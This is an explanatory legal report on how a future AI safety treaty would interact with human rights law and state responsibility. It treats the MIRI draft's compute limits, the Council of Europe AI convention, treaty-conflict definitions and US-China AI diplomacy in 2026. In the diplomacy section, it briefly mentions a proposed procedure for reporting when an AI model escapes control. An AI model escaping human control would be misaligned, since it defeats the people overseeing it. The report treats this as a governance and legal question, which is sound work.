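# How a Future AI Treaty Would Relate to Human Rights Law and the Law of State Responsibility

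## The law that already binds states and the AI treaties under discussion

International law governs how states deal with one another and, especially since 1945, how they treat the people under their authority. It has no legislature, so its rules arise when states agree to them, or when states behave in a settled way and regard that behaviour as a legal duty. Most of these rules are far older than any proposal for a treaty on artificial intelligence. A state that joined such a treaty would already have duties to protect life and privacy, to refrain from force against other states, and to repair the damage that its breaches cause. The new treaty could add to those duties, require something they forbid, or be intended to replace them. Which of these happens depends largely on the kinds of rules involved.

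### Where the rules come from

To identify the law that binds states, lawyers usually begin with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations. Under Article 38, the Court applies treaties, custom and general principles of law, and uses judgments and scholarship to help identify them.

A treaty is a written agreement that its parties intend to be legally binding under international law, whether it is called a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement". States normally join a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. It binds them only once they have ratified it and it is in force. Signing alone creates a more limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties. A signatory must not defeat the object and purpose of the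 treaty it signed, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A treaty creates no duties for states outside it without their consent.

Customary international law binds states without their signing a treaty. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. A practice that states follow only out of courtesy does not create a rule, however widespread it is. Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state, including those that played no part in forming it, except those that objected from the start and kept objecting. The same rule can exist in both custom and a treaty. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the ban on the use of force is customary law as well as a provision of the UN Charter, so the ban would still apply to a state that was not bound by the Charter.

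General principles are the least precise of the sources. They include ideas common to national legal systems, such as good faith and the duty to repair harm, and courts use them mainly when treaties and custom don't settle a question. Lawyers call custom and general principles together "general international law".

States can agree by treaty that most rules of general international law will not apply between them, though there is some dispute about how clearly they must do so. No treaty may depart from a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), however, and under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention a treaty that conflicts with one when it is concluded is void. Few norms have this status. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that codifies international law, gave as examples the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination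 and apartheid, along with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. Freedom of expression and privacy, the rights that a strict AI treaty would most obviously affect, are not among these examples.

### Duties, and what follows when a state breaks them

International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out what states must do, from secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what it then owes. For example, a treaty's ban on very large AI training runs would be a primary rule. If a company in a member state carried out such a run anyway, secondary rules would determine whether the state had committed a breach, and whether the other parties could demand an end to it, compensation, or both. Even a treaty with detailed prohibitions may not specify the consequences of a breach, in which case the general secondary rules apply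 by default.

Human rights law consists mainly of primary rules, found in treaties and custom, that oblige states to respect and protect the rights of individuals, especially people within their territory or jurisdiction. Its core is two UN treaties from 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, alongside regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. States may restrict many of these rights if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A few rights, including the right not to be tortured, allow no restrictions.

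The law of state responsibility is the main body of secondary rules. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. It must then stop the breach and make full reparation. The International Law Commission set out these rules in a 2001 text that never became a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of it as a statement of customary international law.

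The two states that matter most for AI, the United States and China, are bound by different sets of treaties. The United States is a party to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has not ratified. China ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001, while the United States has only signed it. The United States is also not a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China has joined, but it accepts much of that convention as custom. Both are parties to the UN Charter, the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture. If the two governments concluded an AI treaty, each would therefore have different existing obligations under human rights treaties, and an argument that the AI treaty conflicts with the right to free expression would have a stronger basis in treaty law for the United States than for China.

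International law rarely imposes duties directly on companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. It imposes them on states, which then have to regulate the companies through domestic law.

### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress, potentially for decades, towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It is the most demanding of the texts that show how an AI treaty might interact with this existing law, and it comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In this report, "the MIRI draft" means the agreement in that paper, not the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has different institutions.

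The draft's central provision is a limit on the computation used to train a model, which engineers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the draft would prohibit training either model again. To make the limit verifiable, member states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. They would also prohibit concentrations of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

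The draft treaty restricts research as well as computing power, because better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on computing power less effective. On the estimate the paper uses, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The restrictions cover work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that would endanger verification, with explicit exceptions for safe, specific applications such as self-driving cars. States would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers, who by the paper's estimate number only thousands or tens of thousands. These provisions bear more directly on human rights law than the rest of the draft, because they limit what people may investigate and put a small professional group under observation. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking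 researchers and centralising AI infrastructure could serve authoritarian ends, though they think the present AI race carries a greater risk of that kind.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would control the agreement. The Council could admit other states, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The paper calls for global participation but also sets out measures against states that refuse. The first would be export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, followed by sanctions. If a dangerous project continued, the next step would be to disrupt it, which raises issues under the law on the use of force.

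None of this binds anyone. Scher and colleagues describe their text as an example agreement, expect negotiators to revisit the thresholds, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The text is useful to lawyers because a ban with a numerical threshold is specific enough to conflict with other legal rules, which a statement of good intentions seldom is.

### The Council of Europe convention

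On 17 May 2024, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the EU and eleven states outside the Council, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations. The convention requires its parties to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit computing power or ban any class of model.

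Its scope is narrower than that aim suggests. The obligations apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, which include nearly all the leading AI developers, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and to declare which it has chosen. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, and the EU attached a declaration on private actors to its ratification. Article 3 also excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A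 training run is work on a system not yet in use, so most of what the MIRI draft would prohibit falls outside the Council of Europe convention.

Albania signed the convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but not China. Ratification has gone more slowly. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Once these requirements are met, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month.

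In mid-2026 the Dutch treaty database listed no date of entry into force for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, even for the EU. For the convention to bind anyone by December 2026, the fifth ratification had to arrive before the end of August. There is no sign that enough ratifications came over the summer, so it is safer to assume that the convention is still not in force at the end of 2026. Signatories would then have only the limited duty not to defeat its purpose.

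### The human-control clause

The remaining text is a single sentence: "Parties shall take appropriate measures to keep advanced AI under human control." It is an invented example of the sort of language governments could agree on when they can agree on little else.

The sentence is worded as an obligation, since treaties ordinarily use "shall" to impose a duty. But it does not define advanced AI or specify whether control means a person who approves each action, a person who can switch the system off, or just a legal owner. The word "appropriate" also leaves each party room to judge its own efforts. Still, the wording is close to what leaders already use. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese president Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that their countries should cooperate to ensure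 that AI "always remains under human control".

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement devoted to the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of such models, but it is EU legislation for the EU market. The declaration from the AI summit in Delhi is voluntary. In September, some twenty countries and the EU called for control of frontier models. That call is a political appeal, though such appeals may later acquire legal weight.

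The United States and China have moved furthest towards an arrangement of their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led their delegations in a first AI dialogue in September, and at a summit in Washington that month the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for communication about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents their separate statements side by side. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese text to AI. Both commit the governments to "exchange views" and to establish the channel. Neither passage limits what either country may build, and Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

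Even the channel leaves basic questions open. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

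The Shenzhen meeting in November went a little further, at least orally. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows that he described the agreement inconsistently. At one point he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and at another only of "major" military operations. Many uses of AI in war fall under the first description but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so there is no official text to settle which description is correct.

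Trump's own position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

The dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the preparations in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or produced anything in writing.

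Some ideas circulating beforehand were more concrete than anything in the September statements. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a shared classification of AI risks and a procedure for notifying the other side when a model escapes control. The procedure would specify which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if they don't. If the two governments accepted those terms as binding, each would owe the other a duty specific enough for a lawyer to check against the rest of international law.

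## When two obligations add up and when they conflict

A state that takes on a new AI duty keeps its old duties unless something removes them, so a lawyer first has to establish whether the state can honour both. Usually it can, but clashes have become more likely as the number of treaties has grown. *Resolving Treaty Conflicts* (Borgen, 2005) put the number on file with the United Nations at about 50,000. It also noted that lawyers have no generally accepted definition of a conflict between treaties. The lack of a definition matters because the rules that give one norm priority over another normally apply only after someone has found a conflict.

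### Commands, prohibitions, exemptions and permissions

A common starting point is the scheme in *Accumulation and conflict of norms*, a chapter of the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn's book *Conflict of Norms in Public International Law* (2003). It sorts most norms, or legal rules, by their effect on a state's freedom to act. A command obliges a state to do something, and a prohibition obliges it not to. A permission gives it a right to do something, and an exemption gives it a right not to. An AI treaty could easily contain all four. It might require parties to register large clusters of chips, forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, allow parties to license small training runs without asking anyone else, and excuse them from reporting on military systems.

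A permission in this sense has to come from an identifiable norm. Pauwelyn excludes the supposed freedom to do whatever international law does not prohibit, an idea lawyers trace to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. This matters for any treaty that sets thresholds, such as the MIRI draft. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size and is silent about smaller ones, the silence gives its parties no right they could invoke against another rule. They might have such a right if the treaty said that parties "may" conduct smaller runs.

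Two norms can conflict only if they deal with related matters, apply at the same time and bind at least one state in common. Pauwelyn also assesses conflict from the position of one state in its dealings with another. Suppose the United States and China agreed to suppress certain AI research. That duty could conflict with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights for the United States, but not for China, which has never ratified the Covenant. The other state in the relationship need not have joined both treaties. France, as a party to the Covenant, could hold the United States to it even if France had not joined the AI agreement.

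### How norms accumulate

When two norms don't conflict, they accumulate, and the state must comply with both. Often the new norm adds to an existing one, as in Pauwelyn's example of a rule against dumping oil on the high seas and a rule that ships there must emit certain signals. A captain can obey both, just as a government can require AI developers to test their models and report thefts. At other times the new norm only confirms an existing one. The World Trade Organization's rules on disputes, for instance, call for interpreting WTO agreements under the customary rules of interpretation, which were already law.

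A treaty's wording can make two provisions add up even when they appear to contradict each other. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty on trade in goods, introduces its list of exceptions with the phrase "nothing in this Agreement shall be construed to prevent". Pauwelyn treats the rule and the exception as covering different cases, so only one of them applies to any given measure. If a permission lacks such wording, and the rule it contradicts doesn't allow for it either, he finds a genuine conflict.

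References to an earlier treaty can also bring in terms that the new treaty does not state. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which deals with emergency limits on imports, does not repeat the GATT's condition that the emergency result from "unforeseen developments". Dispute panels concluded that the condition had lapsed, but the WTO's Appellate Body reversed them in cases against Korea and Argentina. Pauwelyn attributes the result to the safeguards agreement's explicit references to the GATT. An AI treaty with similar references to the Council of Europe convention might bring in conditions it does not state.

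The leading judgment on norms with the same content is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua complained of American military action and support for armed rebels. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction with a reservation that the Court could hear a dispute arising under a multilateral treaty only if every treaty party affected by the decision was also a party to the case. El Salvador would have been affected but was not a party to the case, so the Court could not apply the UN Charter. The United States argued that the Charter had absorbed the customary rules on the use of force, which would have left the Court with no law to apply on that question.

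The Court rejected the argument, holding that custom continues to exist and apply separately even where a treaty rule has identical content. One reason was that a state may be entitled to suspend a treaty that the other side has broken, while the customary rule remains in force. A treaty may also have its own institutions and procedures, which custom lacks. The two bodies of law on self-defence were also not quite identical. Only the Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and the requirement that self-defence be necessary and proportionate comes from custom, not the Charter's text.

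Suppose an AI treaty prohibited its parties from using AI agents to attack one another's power grids. Customary international law already forbids much of this, because it bans the use of force and intervention in other states' affairs. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a state that withdrew from the treaty would escape its inspections and reporting duties, but the customary prohibitions would still bind it. Michaels and Pauwelyn (2012) observe in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws* that even when norms agree, there is still a question of which ones a court may apply. In *Nicaragua*, the whole claim about the use of force depended on that question.

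The judgment doesn't prevent states from agreeing to replace a customary rule between themselves. But according to the draft conclusions in the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), general law, such as a customary rule, normally survives beside the special law that displaces it. It still guides how the special law is interpreted and applies in full to situations that the special law does not cover.

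### Four situations of conflict

Two obligations conflict when a state cannot meet both. One treaty might require a government to destroy a dangerous model within 48 hours of seizing it, while another requires it to preserve evidence of a crime, including the model, until trial. Obligations can also differ without conflicting. If one treaty requires safety tests every year and another requires them every six months, a state that tests every six months satisfies both.

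Two obligations also conflict when one requires an act that the other prohibits. In Borgen's trade example, State A promises State B access to its market on terms at least as good as any other country gets. A later joins a regional treaty whose members must give their best terms to one another and to nobody else. B can then insist on terms that the regional treaty forbids A to grant. The export controls in the MIRI draft could cause a similar conflict if a member had already promised a country outside the agreement equal access to its chips, unless that promise had a security exception wide enough to cover the controls.

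In both situations, the state will breach one norm by complying with the other. *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* (Yip, 2024) explains that Pauwelyn calls such conflicts "necessary". They differ from "potential" conflicts, in which a breach occurs only if the state exercises a right.

A duty in one treaty may conflict with an exemption in another. An AI treaty might require parties to disclose every serious AI accident, while an earlier treaty between the same states entitles them to withhold information about military equipment. A government can avoid breaching either treaty by disclosing everything, but it then gives up the right to secrecy it negotiated. Whether the treaties conflict depends largely on the scope of the exemption. For example, the national security exemption in the Council of Europe convention frees parties only from obligations under that convention,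 so it would not conflict with a duty under another treaty to open a military data centre to inspectors.

The other kind of conflict is between a prohibition and a permission. Suppose two governments have a technology agreement that expressly entitles each to develop AI models of any size, and both then join a treaty with the MIRI draft's ban on very large training runs. The technology agreement doesn't require either government to train such a model, so each can obey the ban without breaching the agreement. But a government that used its right under the agreement to train one would breach the later treaty.

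### The narrow and the wide definition

Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer who later led the International Labour Organization, proposed the narrow definition in 1953: two treaties conflict in the strict sense only when a party cannot comply with its obligations under both at the same time. It covers cases where the treaties impose incompatible commands, or where one commands what the other prohibits. It leaves out exemptions and permissions, since a state can always decline to use a right.

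Pauwelyn's own definition is wider. In a passage quoted by Kułaga in *Conflict of Treaty Norms and Subsequent Agreements*, he says two norms conflict if one "breaches, has led or may lead to breach" of the other, which covers all four situations. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, reaches a similar position through a "test of violation" taken from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. Borgen goes further and would count cases in which one treaty frustrates the purpose of another without any breach.

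The choice of definition matters when, for example, an old trade agreement forbids its parties to block chip exports to one another and a later AI treaty says the same parties "may" block exports to unmonitored data centres. Under the narrow definition there is no conflict, because a party can comply with both treaties by never blocking an export. The rules that favour a later or more specific norm therefore do not apply, and the old prohibition stays in force. This makes the new permission useless, although the parties presumably wrote it because they wanted to use it. The treaties do conflict under the wide definition, so a court can ask which norm the parties meant to prevail.

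Vranes's main argument against the narrow definition of conflict is that if permissions cannot conflict with obligations, a court has no reason to apply the priority rules to them, and the stricter norm prevails by default. An agreement between states to relax an old rule could then have no effect.

The narrow definition has the advantage of keeping more of the law in operation, since a court that finds a conflict will often disregard one of the norms. *Conflicts of Norms and Jurisdictions* connects the preference for it with a belief that treaties belong to a coherent legal order, in which courts should try to reconcile them. Human rights lawyers also have a reason to favor it. If an AI treaty said that governments "may" monitor researchers, the narrow definition would leave the duty to respect their privacy intact, and no government could claim that the newer text had replaced it.

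On balance, the wide definition is more useful for examining an AI treaty. When a permission conflicts with an obligation under that definition, somebody has to decide which prevails and can take account of the importance of the right at stake. Under the narrow definition, the obligation prevails whether or not the parties wanted that result.

Tribunals may have their own reasons to avoid finding a conflict, whichever definition scholars prefer. Kułaga describes a long series of cases in which investors from one EU country sued another under investment treaties dating from around 1990. The governments argued that later EU treaties took priority. Tribunals repeatedly replied that the two sets of treaties covered different subject matter, so the rule giving priority to the later treaty did not apply. They maintained this even after the EU's court held in *Achmea* that this kind of arbitration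 was incompatible with EU law. Kułaga links their position to the fact that accepting the governments' argument could have deprived them of jurisdiction.

Yip objects to both definitions because they depend on comparing texts. For example, the law of war requires a state that unlawfully occupies foreign territory to restore public order there, which may involve force, while the UN Charter prohibits it from using any force against the other state. On paper this is a command against a prohibition, yet lawyers hardly ever call it a conflict. Yip attributes this to the rules' compatible purposes, since one is meant to prevent war and the other to limit the suffering once war has begun. She would reserve the maxims about later and more specific law for norms that pursue the same purpose by incompatible means. Where the purposes themselves are incompatible, she thinks the solution has to be political.

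The example is less clear than it looks, because the occupier could satisfy both rules by leaving. Yip's test is whether people experience two norms as incompatible in their context, which also gives a government little help in checking a draft before it signs. But she identifies a real danger for AI treaties. A rule that keeps dangerous research secret and a rule that protects scientific publication serve different ends, and one rule being newer or more detailed is little evidence of which end the states thought more important.

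### Interpreting a treaty to avoid conflict

Under a long-standing presumption against conflict, an international court will usually try to interpret two norms as compatible before accepting that they conflict. In the *Right of Passage* case (1957), the ICJ said that a government's text should in principle be read as intended to comply with existing law. The International Law Commission calls this idea harmonisation and says that, when several norms bear on one issue, the interpreter should as far as possible read them as a single set of compatible obligations.

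Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the textual basis for this practice. It requires an interpreter to take into account, together with a treaty's context, "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Lawyers call this systemic integration. The Commission draws two presumptions from it, a positive one that parties rely on custom and general principles for questions their treaty does not expressly resolve, and a negative one that they do not intend to act inconsistently with established principles of international law. Either presumption gives way if the ordinary methods of interpretation lead to another result, except where a peremptory norm is involved.

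Customary international law helps most when the treaty's wording is open to interpretation. For example, the word "appropriate" in the human-control clause could be read to exclude measures that violate the parties' other obligations. A government would then find it hard to use the clause to justify torturing someone suspected of stealing an AI model.

*Oil Platforms* (2003) shows how much a court can do with this method. In 1987 and 1988, American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after attacks on shipping that the United States blamed on Iran. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship that guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries. The United States relied on a clause stating that the treaty did not preclude measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. Although the clause did not mention self-defence, the ICJ used Article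 31(3)(c) to interpret it in light of the general law on the use of force, and concluded that the parties could not have meant it to cover an unlawful attack. Since the American action did not qualify as self-defence, the clause could not justify it.

Iran still lost, because the Court found that the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce that the treaty protected. The first platforms were out of operation when they were attacked, and an American embargo had stopped direct trade in Iranian oil before the second attack.

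Several judges thought the reasoning on the security clause went too far. Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had replaced the treaty's test, whether a measure was necessary, with the more demanding test for self-defence. In her view, the Court had changed the applicable law while presenting the change as interpretation. Thomas Buergenthal stressed that the two states had consented to the Court's jurisdiction over the 1955 treaty only, and that Article 31(3)(c) could not extend that jurisdiction to the rest of international law. The criticism is stronger because the Court could have dismissed Iran's claim without discussing the security clause. Bruno Simma, by contrast, wanted the Court to condemn the attacks more plainly.

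The critics were right that a court needs some word in the treaty to interpret. "Necessary" gave the Court such a word, but perhaps not enough to justify reading in the whole law of self-defence. Still, the judgment is a warning to anyone drafting an AI treaty. A court following *Oil Platforms* would probably not read a clause allowing "all necessary measures" against a prohibited training run as permission to bomb a data centre. A clause that expressly authorised bombing would leave far less room for interpretation, and the court would have to address the conflict openly.

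A treaty between the United States and China raises a further difficulty. Article 31(3)(c) refers to rules applicable between the parties, and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply between these two, so an interpreter could not simply read the agreement in light of it. The Commission accepts that another treaty's rule may still matter if it also expresses customary law or shows what the parties commonly understood a term to mean, but someone would have to prove that the Covenant's rule does either.

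The presumption also rests partly on the fiction that a single lawmaker with coherent intentions wrote all the treaties. Michaels and Pauwelyn note that the usual rules for resolving conflicts work smoothly only if one can imagine such a lawmaker. Governments negotiate different treaties through different ministries, often decades apart. If security officials wrote an AI agreement in a hurry, they might have had no intention about its effect on privacy or free expression.

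### Four pairs of clauses

The table applies both definitions to hypothetical AI treaty clauses as written, before any court tries to resolve a conflict through interpretation. In each case, the state is a party to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as the United States is.

| AI treaty clause | Existing duty | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parties shall require independent safety tests before the release of any frontier model." | Take reasonable steps to protect life (Covenant, Article 6) | Accumulation: the tests add a specific duty to a general one | Accumulation, for the same reason |
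| "Parties may allow any training run below 10^22 FLOP." | Do not knowingly let your territory serve as a base for harming other states (custom) | No conflict: the state can stop a harmful run and comply with both | Conflict if the state relies on the clause to allow a run that it knows is part of an attack |
| "Parties shall share all data from safety tests with one another." | Do not interfere arbitrarily or unlawfully with privacy (Covenant, Article 17) | Accumulation if the state can remove personal details; conflict if the clause requires it to hand over private data without safeguards | The same result, because both norms impose obligations |
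| "Parties shall bar publication of research that advances AI towards superintelligence." | Respect freedom of expression, subject to limited restrictions (Covenant, Article 19) | Conflict wherever the bar goes beyond the restrictions that Article 19 allows; otherwise accumulation | The same result |

The first pair could conflict if the older rule set a maximum as well as a minimum. Yip discusses a stock example in which one treaty requires forty years of copyright protection and another requires fifty. A state can satisfy both by granting fifty. Some lawyers would still see a conflict in the wide sense, because they read the shorter term as a right to stop at forty years. A similar conflict could arise if an earlier agreement entitled governments to accept one safety test as sufficient and a later agreement required three. The duty to protect life contains no such right, so a requirement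 for stricter testing does not conflict with it.

Only the training permission produces different results under the two definitions, and a court might well remove the difference by interpretation. It could read "may allow" to mean that small runs need no approval under the AI treaty but remain subject to every other duty. The permission and the customary duty would then both apply without conflict. A drafter could make that reading almost unavoidable by adding "for the purposes of this Agreement".

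Whether the sharing clause conflicts with human rights law depends mostly on what the data contain. Test results often consist of scores and error reports that identify nobody. Logs of conversations with real users may identify people, and the word "all" in the clause appears to include them. A court that applied the presumption against conflict could read "all data" as all data that a party may lawfully disclose, but this reading would be less convincing the more explicitly the treaty demanded unedited logs.

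Whether the publication ban creates a conflict depends on whether it is lawful under human rights law, which cannot be determined from either definition. If the ban is lawful, the state can comply with both norms; otherwise it has to break one. If the clause said "may" instead of "shall", a government could respect Article 19 by not using its power to ban publication. Jenks would then see no conflict, while Pauwelyn would see one as soon as the government relied on the clause to suppress a paper that Article 19 protects.

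## The test for contracting out of general international law

Treaties rarely cover every issue that can arise between their parties. The human-control clause does not specify what a party owes if a flood disables the safeguards at a data centre, or whether a company whose chips a government has seized must sue in that government's courts before its home state can complain. General international law has rules on both points, and they apply between the parties by default, even though the treaty does not include them. A state that wants to escape one of these rules must show that the parties contracted out of it, meaning that they agreed to set it aside between themselves.

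In *Georges Pinson* (1928), a Franco-Mexican claims commission held that a treaty tacitly refers to general international law for every question it does not expressly resolve in a different way. This default rule can decide a case, as it did in *Loewen v. United States* (2003). A Canadian funeral company brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement, then went bankrupt and reorganised as an American business before the arbitration ended. The agreement had no rule on whether a claimant must stay foreign until the award, so the tribunal applied the customary rule that it must, and the company lost.

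Some treaties have their own courts and remedies, and lawyers have called the most developed of them "self-contained regimes". Simma and Pulkowski concluded in *Of Planets and the Universe* that the general rules on state responsibility still apply to whatever such a regime leaves open. The International Law Commission took a similar view of its own articles on state responsibility. According to the commentary to Article 56, custom continues to govern questions of responsibility that the articles do not cover.

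### Silence about an important rule

The leading case on contracting out of general international law is the ICJ's *Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989). In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the factory of ELSI, a Sicilian electronics company owned by the American manufacturer Raytheon. ELSI went bankrupt, and the United States sued Italy under a 1948 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. Italy objected that Raytheon had not exhausted its remedies in the Italian courts. Customary international law normally requires this before a government can bring an international claim for an injury to one of its nationals.

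The treaty's clause on the Court's jurisdiction did not mention local remedies. According to the ICJ's summary of the case, the United States argued that the local remedies rule did not apply because the clause was categorical. It also argued that the rule could not apply to a request for a declaration that Italy had injured the United States directly by breaking the treaty.

A chamber of five judges rejected both arguments. It accepted that states can drop the local remedies rule by treaty, but it would not hold that they had "tacitly dispensed with" an important principle of customary law without words making that intention clear. It also found no direct injury to the United States separate from the dispute over Raytheon's treatment. Italy's objection still failed because Italy had not shown that Raytheon had an effective remedy left to pursue. The United States then lost on the merits.

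The chamber did not explain what makes a principle "important". The local remedies rule qualified, presumably because it lets a government correct its own wrongs before it faces an international claim. A treaty can set the rule aside in a single sentence. The 1972 convention on liability for damage caused by space objects does this by providing that a claim shall not require the prior exhaustion of local remedies.

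A WTO panel applied the same default to trade law in *Korea – Procurement* (2000), a dispute over contracts for the airport at Incheon. The panel held that customary international law applies between WTO members to the extent that the WTO agreements do not "contract out" from it, either by conflicting or being inconsistent with it, or by containing an expression that implies a different result. The panel therefore considered whether the United States could rely on the general rules about error in the making of treaties, which the WTO agreements do not mention. It decided that the United States could not, because it had had enough warning to discover its mistake. An expression that "implies" a different result sounds easier to find than the clear words that the *ELSI* chamber wanted.

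### Inconsistency or intention

The test in its usual form comes from Article 55 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which provides that the general rules give way where, and to the extent that, special rules govern the same questions. According to the commentary, there must be either "some actual inconsistency between them" or a "discernible intention" that one provision should exclude the other. It isn't enough that both deal with the same subject.

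The commentary's example is *Neumeister*, a case against Austria before the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention contains a specific right to compensation for unlawful detention and a more general provision on compensation for breaches. The court held that the specific right did not displace the general provision, because displacing it would have defeated the aim of the Convention. The court considered it enough to take the specific right into account when applying the general provision.

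The words "to the extent that" in Article 55 allow a treaty to displace the general rules only in part. An AI treaty that excluded compensation for lost profits after the theft of a model would modify the ordinary rule on full reparation, but the state at fault would still have to end its breach.

The International Law Commission's 2006 conclusions on fragmentation explain why special law usually gets priority. It fits the circumstances more closely, often produces a fairer result and may better reflect what the states wanted. The conclusions also give reasons for refusing priority, including the nature of the general rule and the risk that the special rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose. Their formal status is modest because the Commission only "took note" of them and "commended" them to the UN General Assembly, as *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International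 Law Link* (2006) reported. The ICJ later relied on one of them, the principle of harmonisation, in its opinion on climate change.

### Two uses of *lex specialis*

Lawyers often argue about these questions using the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, under which a special rule prevails over a general one on the same matter. An interpreter applying the maxim may either use the special rule to work out what the general rule requires or set the general rule aside entirely.

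*Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the standard example of the first operation. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that using them would violate the right to life in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and others replied that the Covenant was meant for peacetime. The Court held that the Covenant continues to apply in war, except where a state validly suspends some of its provisions in an emergency. But the Covenant prohibits only "arbitrary" killing, and whether a killing in combat is arbitrary depends on the law of armed conflict, which the Court called the *lex specialis*. The specialised law therefore determined what "arbitrary" meant, and the right to life remained in force.

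The difference would matter to a researcher whose messages an AI inspectorate wanted to read. If the AI treaty only helped to interpret the Covenant's ban on "arbitrary" interference with privacy, the inspectors would still have to justify the search under the Covenant. They would not have to if the treaty displaced that ban.

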